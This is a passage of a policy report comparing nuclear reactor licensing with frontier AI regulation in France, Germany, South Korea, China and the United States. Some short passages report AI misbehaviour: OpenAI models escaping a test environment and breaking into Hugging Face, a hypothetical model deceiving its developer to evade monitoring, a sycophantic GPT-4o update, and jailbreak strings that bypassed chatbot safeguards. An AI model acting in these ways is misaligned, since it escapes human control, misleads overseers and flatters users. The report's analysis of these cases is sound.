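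Regulators continued to share information through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, a forum for countries reviewing the same reactors. China's regulator took part and supported the group's conclusions. The programme's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020) says the regulators initially thought the EPR was a standard design, but found that the Finnish, French, British and Chinese versions differed in their backup systems, in which commands took priority, and in how important each system was considered to be for safety. Regulators caused some of these differences, while customers and designers chose others.

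The group found no significant fault in the main digital safety platform, so its members could at least compare their findings on the same equipment. It also warned that extra backups do not always make a reactor safer, because each needs maintenance, and most shared failures come from mistakes in maintenance or calibration. Both the simpler French solution and the British one were therefore defensible.

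### The 7,000 changes at Hinkley Point C

In January 2024, EDF announced higher costs and further delays at Hinkley Point C and said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations. It said the changes had added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete compared with Flamanville. Newspapers began to blame ONR for all 7,000 changes. That October, ONR (2024) published a review of its own influence on the design.

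ONR could not trace the 7,000 changes in detail. It believed that about 5,000 came from the basic design stage between 2014 and 2018, for which no breakdown existed, and 2,000 from the detailed design that followed. EDF had classed 7% of the detailed design changes, or about 140, as having a significant impact, and some of those concerned cost or schedule rather than safety. Before it licensed the site, ONR had accepted 82 changes. EDF and Areva had proposed all of them, some in response to ONR's questions. ONR estimated that the building changes agreed during its assessment had added less than 5% to the concrete and steel. Other increases came from ground conditions, lessons from other EPRs, Fukushima, and British environmental and workplace rules.

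ONR was judging its own work, so its conclusion that its demands were proportionate is not independent. But EDF cooperated with the review, and ONR says EDF never argued that a change cost far more than its safety benefit justified, although British law would have allowed that argument.

The number of changes is a poor guide to their cost. According to EDF, the new control systems and related safety changes increased the number of protection cabinets from 18 to 36. The equipment needed more cooling, and EDF added a floor to two of the four buildings that house safety systems. ONR accepts that the work was harder than EDF and Areva had expected. A few requirements could therefore have been expensive even if they made up a tiny share of the 7,000 changes.

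Some of the British changes later spread to other countries. EDF replaced most of the fibrous insulation around Hinkley's reactor equipment with metal foil, because loose fibres could block the cooling water after an accident, and EDF has done the same for the EPR2 in France. It also added a short straight section of pipe that makes welds easier to inspect, and ONR expects future EPRs to include it. When a vendor builds one country's requirement into its next model, regulators can become more alike without agreeing on a rule.

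### Why no country accepts another's licence

If a reactor fails, its host country bears most of the consequences, and the government has to answer for licensing it. Foreign approval would not protect a minister or regulator from blame. Aircraft, by contrast, cross borders every day, so countries could hardly have international flights without accepting each other's certificates. A shared approval is also more valuable for aircraft because manufacturers build hundreds of copies of the same model, while only a handful of EPRs exist.

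Countries that use the same engineering code can also end up with different requirements because their laws differ. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the example of the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. If the vessel failed, no other system could contain the consequences. British regulators wanted extra tests of how well the metal resists cracking, and proof that inspectors could find any dangerous defect. French regulators had additional requirements for the uniformity of the steel. Each set of checks has a sensible purpose, but a vessel that passes one has not necessarily passed the other. Sites also differ, so a foreign regulator's approval of a design can't show that a particular plant will survive local floods or earthquakes.

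Newer efforts therefore aim to share the work of a review and leave the decision with each country:

- **Shared methods.** The IAEA started the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative in 2022. Its regulators have worked out how to exchange information, review a design jointly before licensing, and use one another's assessments.
- **Joint early reviews.** French, Finnish and Czech regulators examined EDF's small Nuward reactor together, and three more countries later joined them. In 2024 EDF dropped that version of the design and started again, so much of the work concerned a reactor nobody will build.
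- **Bilateral agreements.** American and Canadian regulators have published joint findings on the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Hitachi. In 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to make more use of each other's assessments, hoping to cut licensing from three or four years to about two.

These efforts have led regulators to cooperate more on aligning their requirements and to use foreign assessments, but not to take the further step of mutual recognition. They may save the most time for small reactors, if vendors do sell many identical copies.

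Convergence can also reverse. The IAEA's principles call for keeping radiation risks as low as reasonably achievable, but the NRC has proposed dropping that idea from its rules. Place doubted that American requirements would move far from those elsewhere, because vendors want to sell their designs in many countries. Reactor exporters have to satisfy their stricter customers anyway.

### Safety cooperation between rivals

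Countries can also become more alike by sharing safety technology, but this is harder when they distrust each other. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding argues that political will is often enough to share a simple device, because one side can describe the idea and the other can build its own version. Complex systems depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that experts can't fully write down, so experts from both sides have to work together closely and repeatedly to pass it on.

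Rivals risk exposing sensitive information when they share safety technology. An American specialist can't adapt a safety system to a Russian facility without learning something about the facility, and may reveal something about American ones. In Ding's account, countries shared complex technology successfully when their scientists trusted each other enough to manage that risk. American and Russian laboratories built that trust in the 1990s. American and Chinese weapons laboratories started similar contacts, but these broke down in 1999 after American politicians accused China of nuclear espionage.

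Much of Ding's evidence concerns weapons and the material used in them, which governments guard more closely than power reactors. Civil cooperation with China went further than cooperation on weapons. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that work on nuclear science, power and civil safety began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was a latecomer eager to learn. China also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since it was buying foreign reactors that regulators in their home countries had already studied.

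Official contact is now weaker, at least on nuclear security (protecting material and plants from theft and sabotage). The two governments opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since ended official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre for two days in July 2026, but they did not formally represent their governments.

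## How do the same countries govern AI safety now?

As of December 2026, none of the five countries licenses frontier AI models the way it licenses reactors. France and Germany apply European Union law, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess extreme risks and report serious incidents, with large fines for violations. South Korea has a similar law with a higher threshold and very small fines, which its government is not yet collecting. Of the five, only China requires developers to get official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public, but officials mainly check what the chatbot will say. The United States has no general federal AI law. California regulates frontier developers, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the president is trying to override such state laws.

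### Which models the rules cover

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the laws identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of calculation in training above which extra duties apply. The unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication. For a language model, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

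Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 used in South Korea, California and New York.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments chose computing power as the measure. They would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but often nobody knows what a model can do until after training. A company does know in advance roughly how much computing power it will use, and only a few companies can afford the largest amounts. Belfield's argument assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on computing power. If developers find more efficient training methods, an equally capable model may fall below the threshold.

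The European Commission can designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities as posing systemic risk under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, and it can change the threshold. California's technology department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

The EU's extra duties concern systemic risk, which *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as the risk, specific to the most capable models, of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The EU's code of practice names four such risks that every developer must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. California uses the narrower term "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion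 of damage, in a single incident.

Developers manage these risks through a safety framework, a written plan for testing a model's dangerous abilities, deciding how much risk is acceptable and adding protections. For example, a framework might require a company to add stronger filters and better security before releasing a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon.

### France and Germany: one regulator for frontier models

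The EU's AI Act applies directly in France and Germany, and only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The two countries therefore share a regulator for frontier AI, though they never shared one for reactors. The law also covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU. Developers that publish their models' parameters are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

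Article 55 requires developers of such models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in a voluntary code by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer that follows the law and the code goes through these steps:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.
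2. It confirms its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days.
3. It tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds protections and assesses the model again.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and protections before release.
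5. It monitors the model afterwards and reassesses the framework at least once a year.

The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve any of this. The developer also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, set safety standards that operators must meet.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest of these deadlines is 15 days. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, adds that the developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

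The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission in some other way that they meet them. Signing does not prove compliance, since the code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence.

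### What the AI Office can do

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

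The European Commission prefers to begin enforcing the AI Act with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It keeps formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough. The talks resemble the French nuclear regulator's technical dialogue with EDF and share its disadvantage, which is that outsiders see little of them.

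Formal enforcement has started, though. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

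An incident in July tested the system just before these powers took effect. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported his criticism.

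The office may also be understaffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). France's nuclear regulator has about 2,000. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because nuclear inspectors visit many sites and the AI Office has other units. But 36 people cannot repeat every developer's tests, so the office has to rely heavily on the companies' own results or hire outside experts.

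### What France and Germany still do themselves

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan or controlling safety equipment. National authorities enforce most of these rules. Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, as its main authority. France planned to divide enforcement among existing bodies and have the consumer protection directorate coordinate them.

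Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point.

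The same regulation extended the AI Office's supervision from models to products built on them by the same company, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. National authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. They also supervise most businesses that use another company's AI, so a German employer that buys an American recruitment tool still answers to a German authority.

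If a national authority suspects a breach in a product that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to investigate. The office must say within four months whether it will do so. This divides powers more clearly than the arrangement between Hesse and the federal government over Biblis A, although a national authority may disagree with the office's answer.

The July regulation did not relax the duties for frontier models. It also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and this ban has been in force since 2 December 2026.

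### South Korea's light penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both supports the AI industry and regulates it. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as medicine, lending and the operation of nuclear facilities, must manage risks and provide human oversight. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

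A presidential decree sets the threshold for this last group at 10^26 operations. To qualify, a model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, officials said they knew of no model that met all the conditions, so the frontier rules were largely preparation for later models.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest, and said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths.

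The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the ministry can order a company to stop a dangerous practice, which could cost the company much more. Foreign companies above a certain size must also appoint a representative in South Korea, so that officials have someone to hold responsible.

### China checks services before launch

China's AI rules focus on services offered to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures set no compute threshold, and they exempt research and internal business tools that the public cannot use.

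In practice the filing works much like a licence. A company tests its model, sends the results and a sample of its test questions to the provincial office of the regulator, and waits for officials there and in Beijing to accept them. The national standard for these tests requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions and lists 31 risks, many of which concern politically forbidden content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Hundreds of services had completed the process by the end of 2025.

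Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a visible mark and a hidden one in the file. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and raises the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity violations to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). Officials can also suspend a service.

China addresses extreme AI risks mainly in documents that do not bind companies. It published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The framework is national guidance, unlike the safety frameworks that developers write for their own models. The second version discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of an effort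 to prevent a technological loss of control. That report came from a Chinese-led programme with contributors from Alibaba and Tencent, so it is better evidence of official aims than of what inspectors check.

A Chinese developer could therefore pass the filing process without showing that its model cannot help with a cyberattack or escape human control. But the regulator can already stop a launch, so officials could add extreme-risk tests to the existing process without creating a new kind of licence.

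### The United States: state laws and a federal challenge

In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results with the federal government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, still tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers.

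California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how far they used outside evaluators;
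- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and the state amended it in early 2026 to follow California's wording closely. The act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the act.

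These state laws may not last. Congress could override them with a federal law, which is called pre-emption, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws they considered too burdensome.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Developers have to comply with a state AI law unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down for violating the Constitution or an existing federal law.

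In June 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The audits would still go further than SB 53, which requires no outside audit.

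### The duties compared

The table covers the rules for frontier models, except in China, where it covers the rules for public AI services. The EU deadlines come from the code of practice, so they bind only developers that rely on it.

| Place | What triggers the duties | Approval before release? | Who tests | What developers must report, and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
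| France and Germany (EU) | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | No | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | Serious incidents, in 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, plus advanced technology and serious risk | No | Developer | Results of risk management; the Act sets no incident deadline | 30 million won ($20,000), after the grace period |
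| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Yes, in practice | Developer, then the internet regulator | Illegal content, promptly; larger cybersecurity incidents, within 4 hours | 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), or suspension |
| United States (federal) | No statute for frontier models | No | Federal centre, by voluntary agreement | Nothing specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |
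| California | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | No | Developer | Critical safety incidents, in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | No | Developer | Critical safety incidents, in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. That is 600 times California's maximum for one violation and 30,000 times South Korea's.

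### Releasing one model in all five countries

Suppose this $20 billion company is American and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to release the model as a chatbot in all five countries in mid-December 2026.

The company would have had to notify the European Commission first, probably before training began, because it planned to use twenty times the EU's compute threshold. No other government on the list requires notice at that stage. The company could write one safety framework for both the EU and California. The AI Office would receive the full text, while the public version could leave out trade secrets and security details. The company could reuse much of this work for South Korea if the ministry decided the model met its other conditions.

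The tests would overlap too, because both the EU code and Californian law cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code also covers manipulation. The company would send the EU's AI Office a report before release, then publish a shorter summary for California on release. In South Korea, it would appoint a representative and label the chatbot's output. It would not need approval from any of these governments to launch the chatbot.

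In China, the company would have to file the service and wait, and the tests it had run for Europe and California would cover little of what the regulator asks about. The clearest conflict between the regimes is over subjects the Chinese government forbids. The company would need a separate version of its chatbot that refuses to discuss them, because refusing everywhere would make the chatbot less useful and less honest in other countries. American companies mostly avoid this problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China.

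Suppose that three weeks after release, AI agents running on the model break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did in July, but nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In California it might not have to report at all, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If the model had also deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and this showed a much higher catastrophic risk, California's 15-day deadline would apply. New York's law, which would be in force by then, has similar definitions. South Korea's Act would require the company to have a system for responding, but not to report within a fixed time.

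Differences like these are awkward for a company but rarely force it to break one law to obey another, because it can meet the earliest deadline and send every regulator the same facts. The differences matter more to governments, since one regulator could know about a dangerous failure while another does not.

The result also depends on how much computation the company used to train the model. If it had used 6 × 10^25 operations, and had never used more to train any model, the EU's duties would still apply, but the frontier rules in California, New York and South Korea would not, even if the model were just as capable.

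### What developers do beyond the law

Some developers have gone further than any of these laws require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend).

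None of the laws described here required either company to stop training, so the companies decided for themselves when to pause and for how long. The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model on the market, and Chinese officials can refuse a public launch, but most of the laws' requirements concern documents, tests and reports.

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a company that promises to stop when a model reaches a certain level of danger risks a penalty if it carries on. It can still weaken the promise, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

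## Which of the nuclear drivers also shape AI safety regimes?

Opportunities for opponents to intervene, and the independence and expertise of regulators, affect AI safety regimes much as they affected nuclear ones. Americans worry about AI more than Germans or South Koreans do, yet Congress has passed no general AI law, and the main American rules for frontier developers come from two states. Most of the other nuclear drivers have an AI counterpart that works differently. Governments influence private developers through chips, contracts and subsidies rather than ownership, and the same few models spread around the world without any government choosing them. AI also has features that reactors lack, most importantly that anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it for download, and nobody can recall it.

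The nuclear drivers mostly explained how many reactors each country built. For AI, we need to explain the rules: binding duties and large fines in the EU, light penalties in South Korea, a check before launch in China, and state laws in the United States. We count a driver as shaping AI regimes if its AI counterpart differs between these places in a way that fits their rules. France and Germany share one regime for frontier models, so the five countries provide only four cases. Changes within one country, and episodes that show what officials wanted, are therefore better evidence than the comparison alone.

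### Demand, fuel and competition

Growth in electricity demand best explained which countries kept building reactors. Demand for AI is growing quickly in all five countries, so it can't explain why their rules differ.

Chips are the closest counterpart to imported fuel. Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, which relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Europe and South Korea also depend heavily on American models. The public shares some of the concern about dependence. In a Public First poll of 15 countries in June 2026, more than three quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country, The Next Web reported.

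France and South Korea responded to scarce fuel by building reactors. Governments now respond to dependence on foreign AI by supporting national developers, which gives those governments a reason to regulate lightly. But a country can store uranium for years, while chips soon become outdated, so a government has to keep buying new ones to stay secure.

AI developers compete with one another, so their industry is more like a liberalised electricity market than the monopolies that built the French and Korean nuclear fleets. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. EDF never faced this pressure, because no rival could take its French customers by finishing a reactor first.

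*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, combines an arms race model with a patent race model. It suggests that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that investing in safety can sometimes increase risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. This is a theoretical result, but it gives regulators a reason to check what companies do with better safety tools.

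### State influence without state ownership

Private companies build most frontier models, including in China, where DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund and Alibaba is a listed company. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. China and the United States regulate AI differently even though private companies lead development in both, so ownership explains little of the difference.

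Governments still have considerable influence over developers they don't own. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That July, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality. In early 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. A government that is a large customer can therefore press a developer to change its safety policy without passing a law, and it can press for fewer limits.

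China's government funds chipmakers and influences which chips developers use. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. State nuclear companies had to meet government targets for new capacity, whereas private AI developers mostly set their own targets. But the developers need official clearance to offer a public chatbot, so they have good reason to cooperate with the government.

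South Korea comes closest to the old nuclear model, in which one agency both promoted and regulated the industry, as the American Atomic Energy Commission did. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to develop national AI models and offered them chips and data. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, including Naver's, which had reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen model. The same ministry enforces the safety duties in the AI Basic Act, so if something went wrong it would have to investigate teams it wants to succeed. The Act's light fines and grace period fit this conflict of interest, though the ministry would probably have wanted to avoid burdening a young industry anyway.

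France and Germany show how a government can protect a private company as if the state owned it. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU AI Act, they joined Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Both countries had a promising developer, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, lobbied against strict rules.

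The two governments got only part of what they wanted. The final law kept binding duties for the most capable models, but left much of the detail to a voluntary code and exempted some openly published models from paperwork. Aleph Alpha largely stopped competing to build the biggest models in 2024, so Germany had defended a company that the strictest rules would hardly have affected. In November 2025 France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses, and the EU postponed them the following July. Other governments and many companies wanted a delay too, and the technical standards weren't ready, so French and German lobbying was only one cause.

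Private ownership also leaves major safety decisions to a few chief executives. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares them with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful warning about concentrated power, even though an AI model would cause harm later, when other people misuse it. A nuclear operator needs the regulator's permission to start a reactor, but AI companies outside China can release a model without a regulator's permission.

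### The same models in every country

EDF, a state company, repeated its reactor designs because it alone planned the whole fleet. AI developers get far more standardisation without any government planning it, because a company can run copies of a trained model in data centres for customers around the world. Doubling a builder's experience with a reactor design cut costs by about 8%, whereas a second copy of an AI model costs almost nothing beyond the computers that run it. Governments can do little to adjust this uniformity.

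A flaw can therefore reach every user at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. By contrast, when EDF found cracks in its cooling pipes, it had to shut reactors and replace the pipes one plant at a time. A flaw in AI spreads faster than one in reactors, but a developer that runs the model on its own computers can also fix it much faster.

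Different models can share weaknesses too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made openly available models answer harmful requests, and the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers could not see. Using several models therefore protects a country less than it may appear to, much as having two versions of the Hualong reactor does not protect China against a fault in the core design they share.

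Regulators in different countries may also test the same model for different things. China's checks for forbidden content and the EU's rules on extreme risks overlap so little that a model could satisfy both regulators without either having checked what the other cared about. Companies also add different filters and tools in different products, so the same model can pose different risks. An AI agent that can run programs and use the internet poses risks that a plain chatbot doesn't. The EPR's regulators faced a similar problem when they found that the "standard" reactor differed from country to country.

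### Do worried publics get stricter rules?

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports surveys that the Pew Research Center carried out in 25 countries in early 2025. The table gives the results for four of the five countries, as China was not surveyed.

| | United States | France | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50% | 35% | 29% | 16% |
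| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 49% | 53% | 61% |
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | 44% | 47% | 70% | 55% |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI | 43% | 47% | 71% | 53% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI | 44% | 21% | 33% | 58% |
| Trust China to regulate AI | 13% | 17% | 23% | 21% |

The best available figures for China are less reliable. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos questioned people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. People may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes.

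Polls from 2026 show a similar pattern in the United States. In June, Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that half of Americans think AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. In France and Germany, more than 40% gave neutral answers or did not know, so a serious accident could still change many minds.

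South Koreans are less relaxed about AI than the 2025 table suggests. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that in Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, roughly seven in ten or more adults in South Korea and the United States expected AI to lead to job losses over the next two decades. Pew also found growing concern in some countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

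The wording of the questions affects the results. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries in a Gallup survey, although people in Western countries were very worried. Pew's respondents were more often concerned than excited. "AI" can also mean many things. GZERO Media lists job losses, loss of human control and misuse among the most common fears in the Public First poll, and a law on frontier models would do nothing about job losses.

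Across the countries, public concern about AI is a poor predictor of how strict the rules are. The country with the most worried public has no federal law on frontier models, while Germans are less worried but live under some of the strictest rules. Similarly, public opinion on nuclear power in 1978 was a poor predictor of how many reactors a country went on to build.

Institutions explain more than public opinion does. In all 50 American states, more people fear that AI regulation will be too weak than too strict, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua. Yet California and New York passed laws while Congress did not. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on enforcing state AI laws shows that states' power to regulate AI has defenders in both parties. Opponents of the Shoreham reactor had a similar opportunity through state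 government, but New York can't stop a company from training a model elsewhere the way it could stop a plant on its own territory.

Residents have blocked several American data centre projects over electricity prices, water and noise. This power gives them little control over AI safety, because a developer can build elsewhere and still serve the same customers.

Public opinion influences AI rules less directly in the EU. Dessewffy's argument that people want rules and institutions have yet to act describes the United States better than the EU, which already had binding duties for frontier models. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke in favour of slowing AI development. By December the EU was again considering looser AI rules, while most Europeans didn't trust large technology companies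 with their data (Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026)). Public distrust seems to have influenced the EU less than the governments and companies that asked for more time.

### Regulators and the stability of their rules

Expertise matters at least as much for AI as it did for reactors. The works on domestic safety that Hatz reviews tend to recommend an outside oversight body that has a clear mandate and its own technical experts, and can monitor a system from development to use. Some add that private auditors could check a company's management and security while public officials carry out the most safety-critical tests. This division of work would suit the AI Office, which has few evaluators of its own. But South Korea's forged cable tests show the risk of relying on testing firms that depend on the companies they check.

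None of the five countries has an AI regulator as independent as the American nuclear regulator used to be. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which also promotes a European AI industry. China's internet regulator answers to the Communist Party's leadership. The American testing centre has no power to compel developers, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the centre's name and told it to support innovation. French and South Korean nuclear regulation had similar arrangements for decades.

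Divided authority carries over almost directly to AI safety. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues for clear, central federal rules, citing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies use nuclear technology under a single federal regulator. That is a reasonable case for uniform rules, but Congress later broke up that regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, for neglecting safety.

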